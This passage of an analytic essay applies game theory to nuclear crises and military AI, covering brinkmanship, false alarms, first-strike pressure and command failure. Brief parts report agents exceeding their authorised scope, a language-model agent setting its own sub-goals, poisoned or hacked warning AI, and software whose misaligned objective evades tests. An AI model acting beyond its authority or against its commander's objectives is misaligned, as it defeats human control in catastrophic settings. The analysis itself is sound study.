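Each side gets about 4.76 on average, less than the 5 it would get if neither used the technology. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a treaty against automated launch, but in this game a treaty would raise each side's average by only about 0.24. If either side were sure that the other would comply, it could get 10 by cheating.

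False alarms make a device less tempting. The only side with a device gets 10 − 110*e*, which is better than the compromise payoff of 5 only if the false-alarm rate *e* is below about 4.5%. B would accept twice that rate when it expected to lose the island outright. A government that expects a tolerable compromise therefore has less reason to risk using an unreliable device.

The 0.23% chance of war offers little reassurance, because it depends on each side judging the other's intentions correctly. Suppose both governments believe there is a 3% chance that the other will install a device. Installing then appears to have an expected payoff of 6.7, against 4.85 for holding back, so both install. An estimate less than two percentage points below the equilibrium rate is therefore enough to raise the frequency of war from one in 441 crises to every crisis.

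## Escalation as a contest in risk-taking

A device that attacks any landing force threatens A with near-certain war. Most threats in a crisis only make war more likely, as when a government sails its ships close to the opponent's or puts its bombers on alert. Brinkmanship means pressuring an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

Schelling saw risk-taking as another way to make a nuclear threat believable. A government that would never start a nuclear war on purpose can still credibly threaten to do something that might lead to one by accident. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He compared two nuclear powers to mountaineers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither would jump, but one can start dancing on the loose gravel, and the other may give in to make him stop.

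The political scientist Robert Powell turned this idea into a formal model. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work on the Cuban missile crisis as support for the idea. Trachtenberg found that leading US officials thought nuclear war could start without either side deliberately choosing it, accepted some risk of this, and used that risk to pressure Moscow.

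### The critical risk

Suppose nobody holds the island yet and both fleets are already close to it. In each round, each fleet can stay or withdraw. If only one withdraws, it gets 0 and the other side takes the island, worth 10. If both stay, a collision or a nervous captain starts a war with probability *r*, in which case each side loses 100. Otherwise the crisis goes on to another round.

A is deciding whether to stay for one more round, and is sure that B will withdraw at the end of it. Staying brings A an average of

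10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 10 − 110*r*,

which is better than 0 as long as *r* is below 10/110, or 9.1%. This is A's critical risk, the highest probability of war it will accept rather than concede. It equals the limit on the false-alarm rate of B's device because the stakes are the same.

Powell calls the critical risk a state's "resolve" and gives a general formula. If winning is worth *w*, conceding costs *s* and disaster costs *d*, a state will run the risk as long as *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* is at least −*s*. The highest such risk is

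*R* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

Suppose A's leaders would be humiliated if they withdrew, and that this counts as a loss of 5. Their critical risk rises to 15/110, or 13.6%. If there were no humiliation but they expected to lose only 50 in a war, their critical risk would be 10/60, or 16.7%. Powell concluded from this effect of smaller expected losses that an American missile defence would probably make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely unless it worked extremely well, because Washington would press its disputes harder. Leaders who trusted software to limit the damage of a war would have the same reason to take more risks.

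The critical risk is the most A should accept if it is sure that B is about to withdraw, and A can seldom be sure. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B will withdraw, and plans to withdraw itself if B stays, the most risk it should accept falls to 4.8%. A round with a 5% risk is worth it only if A puts the chance of B's withdrawal above about 53%.

If both governments knew each other's critical risk, there would be no crisis, because the side with the lower one would withdraw at once. In Powell's full model, they are uncertain about it, and each decides how high to let the total risk climb before it quits. The government with the lower limit quits first, after both have run the risk up to that limit. Powell compares this to an auction in which every bidder, including the losers, pays the second-highest bid. In his main example, each side thinks it equally likely that the other's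 critical risk is above or below 10%. A state whose own critical risk is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because accepting more risk would improve its chances of winning without guaranteeing a win.

Powell also reports Barry Nalebuff's result that, in equilibrium, the total risk states run does not depend on how fast the danger grows. If each day of a crisis becomes more dangerous, governments quit sooner and end up running the same risk as before. On this logic, a military AI system that everyone knew to be dangerous would shorten crises without causing more wars.

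### When the first war is conventional

Powell's states go straight from a crisis to a catastrophe. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, published in the journal *International Organization*, puts a conventional war in between, which may turn nuclear by accident. The two players are a defender and a challenger. With B as the defender of the island and A as the challenger, they move as follows:

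1. B chooses the size of its conventional forces, measured by *p*, its probability of winning a conventional war. Larger forces cost more.
2. A observes this choice and either challenges B or leaves the island alone.
3. If A challenges, B yields or fights.

Once the war begins, neither side makes further decisions. The war can end in a nuclear exchange, which occurs at a rate *n*, or in a conventional victory, which occurs at a rate α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where α is a constant. The rate of conventional victory is lowest when *p* is one half, so evenly matched armies fight longest, which leaves more time for an accident. The chance that the war turns nuclear is *n* divided by the sum of the two rates. Schram lists automated launch decisions, larger arsenals and accident-prone forces among the things that raise *n*.

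B needs enough force for two purposes. War has to look bad enough to A that A does not challenge, and good enough to B that B would really fight. Let *v* be the value of the island, *c* the cost of each month of fighting and *N* the loss from a nuclear exchange. Schram allows these to differ between the two sides, but if they are equal, A holds back when *p* is at least

α*v*/(*c* + *nN*),

and B is willing to fight when *p* is at least

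1 − α*v*/(*c* + *nN*).

B must meet the higher of the two requirements. A rise in *n* frightens both the challenger, which lowers the first requirement, and the defender, which raises the second.

The following table applies this to the island, with *v* = 10 and *N* = 100. The other values are invented: α is 1 and each side loses 12.5 per month of fighting, so an evenly matched war lasts about a week.

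| Monthly rate of nuclear accidents (*n*) | Winning chance B needs to be willing to fight | Winning chance B needs to discourage A | Winning chance B needs to deter A | Chance that a war fought at that level turns nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 43% | 57% | 57% | 1.2% |
| 0.15 | 64% | 36% | 64% | 3.4% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 27% | 73% | 4.7% |

A little nuclear danger saves B money, because B can then deter A with a smaller army. If the danger rises beyond a certain point, B needs a larger army again, because without one it would not dare to fight, and A would know this. A government that automated part of its launch system to economise on troops might therefore end up needing more. Schram expects nuclear danger to help the defender mainly where both sides value the prize highly, as with West Germany in the Cold War, and to hurt the defender where neither side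 does.

In the same model, wars become rarer as *n* rises, and a defender that expects to fight tries to keep the war short, sometimes by sending more troops than it otherwise would. Schram suggests that this helps explain why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops to crush the Hungarian revolution of 1956 instead of showing restraint. Schram acknowledges that there are other possible explanations, because governments have many reasons to end a revolt quickly.

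Some of the assumptions limit what we can learn from the model about AI. In the model, only the defender can arm, the dispute must not threaten either state's survival, and quick wars are safe. Schram leaves to future research the possibility that rapid decisions themselves raise the risk of escalation, which is one of the main worries about command-level AI. If software halved the length of a war but tripled the rate of accidents, the war would be more dangerous.

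Finally, both governments know *n*. An extension of the model lets B hide how much it values the island, but neither side is ever mistaken about how likely an accident is.

### Risk that leaders cannot see

With AI, this last assumption is hard to defend. A government may not know how often its own software misreads a radar track, and it knows even less about how that software will interact with the opponent's.

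Suppose both governments believe that each further round of escalation near the island carries a 5% chance of war. That estimate was correct when people ran everything, but both governments have since installed systems that react to each other's movements. These systems add an independent risk of about 8.4% per round that nobody has measured, which raises the true chance of war to about 13% per round.

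If A is sure that B is about to withdraw, it expects an average of 4.5 from staying (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100). The true risk of war is 13%, so the true average is −4.3 (0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 100). A therefore stays when it should not, since the risk is above its critical level of 9.1%. If both sides stay for three rounds, the chance of war is 34% (1 − 0.87³) rather than the 14% they believed (1 − 0.95³), and the expected joint loss from war is 68 rather than 29.

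Even the 14% is above the critical risk, so A would have refused a single gamble with those odds. But A took the risk in rounds, and each time it considered only the next 5% and hoped that B would give way before another round was necessary. That hope should fade as B keeps refusing to withdraw, so a careful government would often stop before the third round.

If both sides had known the true figure, they would not have stayed for even one round. The damage comes from the difference between the real risk and the risk leaders believe they are running. The same is true in Schram's model. If both governments think *n* is 0.05 when it is really 0.15, B will fight with a 57% chance of winning, although it would want 64% if it knew the truth. The chance that the war turns nuclear is then about 3.5%, nearly three times what they believe.

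Being the only side to learn the true risk can be a disadvantage. If B tests its systems and learns that the risk is 13%, it has to withdraw, while A, which still believes the risk is 5%, stays and takes the island. B could share its test results, but A would suspect a trick, because B would make the same claim if it simply wanted A to leave. A government that expects such contests therefore has a selfish reason not to examine its own software too closely.

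Suspecting a problem doesn't help leaders much. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 13%. The average is 9%, just below the critical risk, so A stays if it is sure that B will withdraw. If B stays too and nothing goes wrong, the lower figure becomes a little more likely, and A's estimate falls to 8.8%. A's reasoning is sound, yet it makes A slightly more willing to take risks after each narrow escape.

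### Johnson's warning and the CSIS games

Johnson argues that AI makes brinkmanship so hard to control that the risks outweigh any bargaining advantage. He expects faster operations to leave leaders less time to interpret signals, and he expects disinformation and cyber attacks on command networks to cause more accidents and false alarms. AI tools could in principle give commanders more time by sorting information for them. But they also speed up the fighting, and Johnson thinks the faster pace would leave too little time for careful diplomacy.

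Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, applies the argument to small wars. The paradox is that two nuclear powers may feel freer to fight each other on a small scale because both fear all-out war. Johnson disagrees with the many strategists who conclude that this fear reliably limits escalation. He thinks small conflicts carry a real risk of nuclear use, which states may try to exploit. In his two fictional scenarios, AI-enabled weapons turn a fight between the United States and China near Taiwan into a nuclear one.

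Johnson offers the stories as illustrations of how this could happen, not as predictions. He also calls his argument about brinkmanship "mostly deductive", since there has been no war between nuclear powers armed with AI. The deduction also has a gap, because more danger does not by itself mean more wars. Leaders who see the danger can withdraw earlier, as in Nalebuff's result. Johnson's conclusion therefore depends on leaders underestimating the danger. He says they might, because people under pressure overrate their control over events and defer too readily to machines.

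Some experimental evidence seems to point the other way. For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers ran two crisis games in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally against Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly split them into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capability, and the other was told that it was unknown. Their briefings were otherwise identical.

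The crisis had three rounds. In the first, players responded to a dispute by choosing three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, they responded to a limited missile strike on the ally, and in the third, to large conventional attacks that also hit Green's early-warning radars and satellites. In the last two rounds, they also rated the risk that their own response would lead to nuclear escalation, on a scale from one to six.

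The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings in either round, in how forceful their first responses were, or in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack. The only significant difference came in the last round, when players who did not know Purple's AI capability chose a more aggressive conventional response. Some of them argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning striking hard to end the fighting quickly. This resembles the decisive use of force in Schram's model, but the motive there is fear of a long war, whereas these players were trying to make up for missing intelligence.

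The CSIS games are too small to support the conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. If the 29 players were split about evenly, a statistical test would reliably detect only differences between the groups that were at least roughly as large as the ordinary spread of individual answers. CSIS itself calls for more players, including more from outside the United States, and for games that compare rivals with different amounts of AI. These games varied only what players knew about the rival's AI, so they can't show what happens when a rival has more of it. Purple also followed a script and escalated no matter what Green did, so the players' decisions could not prevent or cause a war.

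The ratings also measure the risk players perceived, not the actual risk Johnson warns about. If AI adds danger that experienced officials do not notice, their ratings should stay the same, as they did in these games. The result therefore fits the example of the 5% and 13% risks as well as it fits the view that AI adds no danger.

### The leader who still has to choose

In the account so far, war breaks out with some probability. Pauly and McDermott, two political scientists who study the psychology of nuclear crises, object that this leaves out leaders' decisions. They argue that Schelling and Powell treat escalation after an accident as automatic, when the uncertain part is how the leader will react. A ship collision or a stray missile leads to nuclear war only if a leader responds by starting one. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and Soviet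 forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, yet neither government responded by going to war.

Pauly and McDermott trace the risk in a crisis to three sources. The most familiar is accidents, but a leader must still decide how to respond to one. The second is weak self-control, which affects that decision because a frightened or humiliated leader may want revenge or act on a false alarm. The third is weak control of others, such as officers with advance permission to fire, or an adversary who makes his own choices in a limited war. They add that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events and to see the opponent as more united than it is. A leader who overestimates the opponent's unity will mistake a local commander's blunder for a deliberate order.

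A formal model can accommodate much of this. The risk of war in a round is the probability of an incident multiplied by the probability that a leader responds to it with war. If there is a 25% chance of an incident and a 20% chance of such a response, the risk is 5%. Suppose software then halves the time for a decision and presents the incident as a deliberate attack, and the chance of a warlike response rises to 52%. The risk rises to 13%, although incidents are no more frequent. An assessment that counted only the system's malfunctions would miss the entire increase.

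The model can include the other sources of risk in similar ways. Humiliation makes conceding worse, which raises the critical risk. The humiliated leaders in the earlier example have a critical risk of 13.6%, so they might stay even if they knew that the true risk was 13%. A modeller can represent an officer with permission to fire as another player with his own payoffs, and overconfidence as a mistaken belief about *r*. Revenge is harder to treat as a payoff because it would have to be worth more than 100 to outweigh the losses from war. It makes more sense to include it in the probability that a leader loses control.

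Pretending to lose control can also create real danger. In 1969 Richard Nixon sent 18 nuclear-armed B-52 bombers toward Soviet airspace to make Moscow and North Vietnam think he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. The North Vietnamese thought he was calculating and bluffing, and noted that he was pulling American troops out anyway. But two of the bombers flew so close together that an Air Force report called the operation unsafe. In the model's terms, Nixon raised the probability of an incident without making B any more likely to withdraw.

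Changes of mood during a crisis are much harder to include. The calculations above assume that leaders have fixed payoffs and can foresee their own later choices. But a president who begins a crisis calmly may be furious by the third round without having expected it. A modeller could write a rule for how anger grows, but there are no good data to estimate it from, and with enough freedom in choosing the rule, the modeller could fit any outcome. Pauly and McDermott don't fill this gap, because they analyse the individual decision-maker and do not model how the two sides respond to each other.

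An analyst can still calculate how poor a leader's self-control would have to be to change the result. If the chance of an incident is 25%, the round's risk exceeds A's critical risk when the chance of a warlike response is above about 36%. Nobody can measure this second chance precisely for a real president, but analysts may be able to judge whether a particular system's deadlines and way of presenting an incident would push it above 36%.

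## False alarms, speed and the pressure to strike first

A president who hears that missiles are on the way has to judge whether the report is true. If he already fears that the enemy is about to fire, he may strike before he finds out. Command-level AI could affect both how accurate the report is and how much he fears an attack.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose B's warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods when nobody is attacking. Suppose an attack comes in one of every 10,000 periods. When the alarm sounds, the probability that B is under attack is only about 9%.

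Counting cases shows why. A million periods contain 100 attacks, and the system detects 99 of them. It also gives about 1,000 false alarms in the 999,900 quiet periods, so only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms are real. The general formula is Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence with the *prior*, the probability of an attack as B saw it before the alarm:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09.

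A device that retaliates automatically acts on every alarm, but B's leaders can consider how likely this one is to be real. That depends heavily on their prior estimate of the chance of an attack. If a crisis has convinced them that the chance in the current period is 1 in 100, the same alarm from the same equipment should lead them to put the probability of an attack at 91%. If they have overestimated the chance of an attack, they will also overestimate the probability that the alarm is real.

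Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack makes false alarms much rarer. In War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre explain that the United States requires two independent sensing methods, such as satellites and ground-based radars, to confirm a possible missile attack. If B does the same with two sensors of the quality described above, both will report about 98 of the 100 attacks, and both will give a false alarm in only about one period in a million. A double alarm is then 99% likely to be real, but B now misses about two attacks in 100 instead of one.

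The improvement depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose B uses one AI model to interpret data from both. Once the model has classified a flash in a satellite image as a launch, it may be more likely to classify a faint radar echo as a missile. The following table shows the effect of the model repeating some of its false alarms on the second sensor.

| Share of false alarms repeated on the second sensor | Real double alarms per million periods | False double alarms per million periods | Chance that a double alarm is real |
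|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent sensors) | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Half | 98 | 500 | 16% |
| All | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |

If the model repeats even one error in ten, a double alarm is no more likely to be real than false. If it repeats every error, the second sensor gives B no added protection.

Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should therefore require two AI systems, with different algorithms and different training data. That would help if the two failed in different situations. But there is no large record of real nuclear attacks to learn from, as Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Designers have to train on simulated attacks, and two models trained on similar simulations may fail in the same situations. An enemy can also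 deliberately cause both systems to make errors at the same time. Many of the experts consulted for RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs.

A human watch officer could be the independent check, but automation bias makes that check less reliable. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people without the aid did better. Those with it missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The bottom rows of the table apply to an officer who behaves this way.

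### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning computers. Other American command centres saw the same attack, but their displays drew on the same source, so they could not independently confirm it. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes. The error arose in the computers that combined the sensors' data. An AI model that merges all the warning data into one picture would have the same role as those computers.

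The other famous case began near Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Nazir and Imtiaz describe in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* how Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's screen showed that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov reported a malfunction. According to War on the Rocks, he was suspicious because the alert showed so few missiles and the early-warning radars had not detected any.

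Suppose only one real first strike in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Bayes' rule then lowers the chance that the attack is real from the earlier example's 9% to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, but Petrov's reasoning had the same form. He drew on knowledge of how a country would start a nuclear war. Software that recognises the heat of a rocket engine doesn't have that knowledge unless its designers put it there.

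Horowitz thinks a nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the early-warning system. But Podvig says Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before retaliating. This safeguard depended on their willingness to let an enemy strike first.

### When waiting looks dangerous

Suppose the dispute over the island has brought both sides' main forces within range of each other. Each side's losses in a war now depend on who fires first, so the table no longer uses the flat loss of 100. It also leaves out the island's value of 10, which is small by comparison.

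| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −60 |
| **A strikes** | −60, −100 | −80, −80 |

Let *q* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will strike. Waiting brings A an average of −100*q*. Striking brings −80*q* − 60(1 − *q*), or −60 − 20*q*. A does better by striking if

−60 − 20*q* > −100*q*, that is, if *q* > 60/80 = 75%.

The game has an equilibrium in which both sides wait and another in which both strike. Both sides are better off if neither strikes, and neither wants to attack an opponent who will wait, unlike in Chicken, where each side wants to press on if the other will turn back. But in this game, fear that the other side will strike is enough to start a war.

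Now suppose faster systems let the side that strikes first destroy more of the enemy's forces before they can respond, so that its own loss falls from 60 to 20. A's expected payoff from striking is then −20 − 60*q*, and it strikes if *q* is above 20/40, or 50%. A still prefers peace, since 0 is better than −20, but it needs much less evidence of danger to strike.

The lower threshold also makes false alarms more dangerous. With one sensor, an alarm raises B's estimate of the chance of an attack above 75% if B already put it at about 1 in 330. An initial estimate of about 1 in 1,000 is enough to pass 50%. Faster weapons on both sides can therefore make a previously harmless sensor error a reason for war, even if such errors become no more frequent.

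Burgess Laird describes this pressure without a formal model in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A state that faces weapons acting at machine speed will fear a sudden, heavy blow and may strike first to avoid fighting from a much weaker position. Laird also imagines NATO using swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltic states. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks as these targets. Moscow might therefore interpret the strikes as the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal, and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons while it still could.

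B's threshold falls as soon as B believes A can find its missiles, whether or not A can. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported the concern that faster analysis of more sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable.

### How fear feeds on fear

Each side also has to consider what the other fears. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and a short calculation shows how it can grow.

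Suppose each government sees a 30% chance that the other has already decided to attack. A government that has not decided to attack will do so only out of fear, once its estimate of the chance that the other will attack passes a threshold. Outsiders do not know the exact threshold. With slower systems, assume it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. Since 30% is below that range, neither government attacks out of fear, so both estimates stay at 30% and both sides wait.

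Faster systems lower the range of thresholds to between 25% and 75%. A must now consider that a fearful B that sees a 30% chance of attack will strike if its threshold is below 30%. This is true of a tenth of the possible Bs that have not already decided to attack, which raises A's estimate of the chance of attack by 7 points to 37%. B can reason about A in the same way, so each side must now allow for an opponent whose own estimate is 37%. That raises the estimate to 47%, and repeating the reasoning raises it to 61%, 80% and then 100%. Both governments therefore strike, although their thresholds average 50% and each first put the chance of attack at only 30%.

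With a starting suspicion of 20%, nothing would have happened, because even the most nervous government has a threshold of 25%. Real leaders are unlikely to reason through five steps, but they can reach the same result by reacting to each other's moves. For example, A disperses its aircraft as a precaution, B mistakes this for preparation for an attack and puts its missiles on alert, and A's analysts report the alert.

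### Machines that answer each other

Automated systems can go through a similar cycle much faster, with actions instead of beliefs. Suppose A's patrol drones answer each hostile move near the island with a response 30% stronger, while B's answer with one 10% weaker. B's commanders have some reason to think their system is calming. But each full round multiplies the strength by 1.3 × 0.9, or 1.17, so the responses keep getting stronger.

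If each response takes ten seconds, and officers need four minutes to understand the exchange and stop it, the drones complete 12 rounds in that time and their responses become more than six times as strong as at the start. If each response takes one second, they become more than 100 times as strong within a minute, unless the drones run out of weapons first. If B's responses were instead 30% weaker, each round would multiply the strength by 0.91, and after four minutes of the slower exchange the responses would be about a third as strong as at the start.

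Whether the exchange grows or fades depends on both states' systems, so neither state can find out by testing only its own. B could run thousands of trials of its drones against each other and see every exchange fade, but an exchange with A's system could still grow.

Actual responses would come in steps, such as a warning, a radar lock and a shot, and a system might ignore some moves. Laird points out that when a side slows its operations to signal that it is willing to talk, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity may respond by attacking. In the example, a weaker move by one side would then produce a stronger one by the other.

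The usual real-world example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within the next twenty. US regulators traced its start to a fund's automated program for selling stock-index futures, which set its pace by the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader whose fake orders, they said, had contributed to the fall. Each program followed a rule that made some sense by itself, and none of their owners wanted a crash.

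Markets, however, have an authority over all the participants. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No comparable authority can pause the drones of two hostile states, and nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. A trading firm unsure what is happening can also protect itself by switching its programs off, as several did that day, but a side that stops on its own in the first-strike game risks the loss of 100.

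The analogy also overstates the speed of most fighting. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in a second, while a destroyer needs hours to reach a new position, and officers can use some of that time to think. The analogy fits cyber operations and missile defence much better than it fits a naval blockade.

### The RAND wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame that explored these problems with human players. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems (Yuna Huh Wong, in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming*, 2020).

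Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a move-by-move account of the wargame. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, but China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side was baffled, and the blockade failed. China next sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States began to hunt Chinese submarines, China shot down unmanned aircraft involved in the search. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine.

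These were the first deaths of the game. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalled. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, though, the main causes seem to be an order that the other side couldn't interpret and the belief that destroying unmanned equipment carried little risk. China could sink a cargo ship without killing anyone, but the response killed a submarine's crew. Nothing in that sequence required a machine to act within seconds. Based on the moves in the Sasakawa account, the game therefore supports the worry about misread actions better than the worry about speed.

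RAND also found that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This resembles Schelling's commitment device, but China did not react to the exercise, which suggests the signal did not always have much effect. According to Sasakawa, RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces are machines, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. China was closer to the second arrangement, which gave it the initiative because the more cautious allies mostly reacted to its moves. A government concerned only with its own advantage might therefore decide to copy China.

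This was a single exploratory game with no comparison group, so it can't show that the same players would have behaved better with ordinary ships. It also relied on assumptions about how future autonomous systems would behave. RAND recommended further games.

### The case for AI in warning

Most published opinion on AI and nuclear weapons is negative. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) used a chatbot to search for work published since 2022 and got several hundred hits. He found mostly fears of instability and escalation after excluding articles that expressed the US military's views. But a count of opinions is weak evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many of the same experts also see possible stabilising effects, for instance from better early warning.

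The strongest argument for faster detection is that it can give leaders time to check an alarm. Suppose that in a crisis, B puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. A satellite alarm raises this to 91%, which is above both thresholds in the first-strike game. If software raises the alarm early enough for B to wait for an independent radar, and the radar detects nothing, the estimate falls back to about 9% and B no longer has a reason to strike. Horowitz adds that faster detection could give leaders more time to deliberate and reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning.

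In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) reports that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 to assess whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Agahi cautions that recognising a launch is easier than knowing whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context.

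More accurate software makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes each remaining one more dangerous. If software cuts the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the probability that an alarm in quiet times signals a real attack rises from 9% to about 50%, so B's leaders should take each alarm much more seriously. With a threshold of 75%, a single alarm is enough reason to strike once the prior reaches about 1 in 3,300, instead of 1 in 330. B should still want the better software, provided that its leaders know how accurate it is.

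B's leaders may trust their warning system too much or too little. Horowitz says people typically trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about as much as they should. If B's leaders believe that their system has the lower false-alarm rate when it really has the higher one, they will treat an alarm that has a 9% chance of being real as if it had a 50% chance. If they underrate a good system, they may ignore its evidence that a warning is false. Horowitz recommends training and experience with AI, which can reduce both errors. Depp and Scharre point out that the wording of a system's reports also matters. Software trained to detect the fuelling of a missile could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". The second is a conclusion about intentions that the software has no evidence for, and an analyst who reads it may not look any further.

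Earlier warning could also help an attacker. As War on the Rocks observed in 2022, the analysis that gives commanders more time can also help them anticipate an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike and pre-empt the strike more quickly. Whether B uses the extra minutes to check the warning or to attack depends on its payoffs, especially how much worse it is to be struck first than to fire at the same time.

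Horowitz therefore gives most weight to second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after an attack. If hiding B's missiles reduces its loss from being struck first from 100 to 85, its threshold in the original game rises from 75% to 92%. He expects states with secure forces to see little need for risky uses of AI, but thinks vulnerable ones such as North Korea or even Pakistan may be more tempted by automation. He also doubts that AI will soon make hidden forces easy to destroy. A truck carrying a missile can move before a strike arrives, and tracking submarines would require huge numbers of sensors and better batteries and communications.

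A state trying to avoid war therefore benefits when its opponent's missiles are hard to find. If A gets better at tracking B's submarines, it may gain an advantage in a war, but it also lowers the level of fear at which B would start one.

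## Command failure: when the system does what its commander would not

Economists call someone who delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. Problems arise when the agent wants something the principal does not, or knows things the principal cannot check. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) treats national leaders as agents of their countries. A leader who would keep much of the plunder and suffer few of the losses may start a war that is bad for the country as a whole.

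A commander who relies on AI is also a principal, and can suffer a command failure even when nobody disobeys him. How the failure could have been prevented depends on where it began.

| Source of failure | Example at the island | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | The system reports a fishing fleet as a landing force | A report that does not pass through the same system |
| Wrong objective | The system sees the situation correctly but minds a war less than the commander does | Comparing the risks it accepts with the commander's own limit |
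| Misread intent | Told to keep ships away, the system fires on one that the commander only wanted to warn | Having the system state its plan before it acts |
| Approval without checking | An officer accepts any of these errors because the system is usually right | More time, better training and fewer decisions to approve |

Misread intent is a growing problem because software now receives orders in ordinary language. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, describes a language-model agent ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector. It might set its own sub-goals, and reorder them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for a human. Davidovic argues that such agents are attractive because they can interpret orders and take the initiative, but that this same ability leaves human judgment with little effect. She concedes that it is unclear how far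 armed forces have gone in using agents this way. Orders about escalation are usually vaguer than orders about a sector of sky, so the software has to interpret more.

Annett and Giordano (2025) state in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that current systems cannot accurately interpret intent. They would give software more freedom to sort intelligence than to choose targets, which a human should approve immediately. In 2026, AI developers found that some of their own agents had exceeded the scope the developers had authorised.

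### An agent that minds war less

Both fleets are near the island again, and A has handed the decision to stay or withdraw to its software. A's commander counts a war as −100, so his critical risk is 9.1%. The software counts it as −40, perhaps because its developers trained it in exercises that counted sunk ships but not bombed cities. Its critical risk is

10/(10 + 40) = 20%.

If the next round carries a 15% risk of war and B is about to withdraw, staying is worth 2.5 on average by the software's payoffs (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40), but −6.5 by the commander's (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). The software therefore stays when the commander would have withdrawn.

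Tests could easily miss this failure, because the software and the commander disagree only when the risk is between 9.1% and 20%. At 5% both would stay, and at 25% both would withdraw, so exercises that included only calm and desperate crises would show perfect agreement.

The commander can protect himself by asking the software for the risk instead of a recommendation. If it reports 15% and the figure is right, he can apply his own payoffs and withdraw, and the software's wrong objective does no harm. If it reports only "stay", he cannot tell whether its risk estimate is low or its objective gives the danger less weight than he does.

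### Why a state might want such an agent

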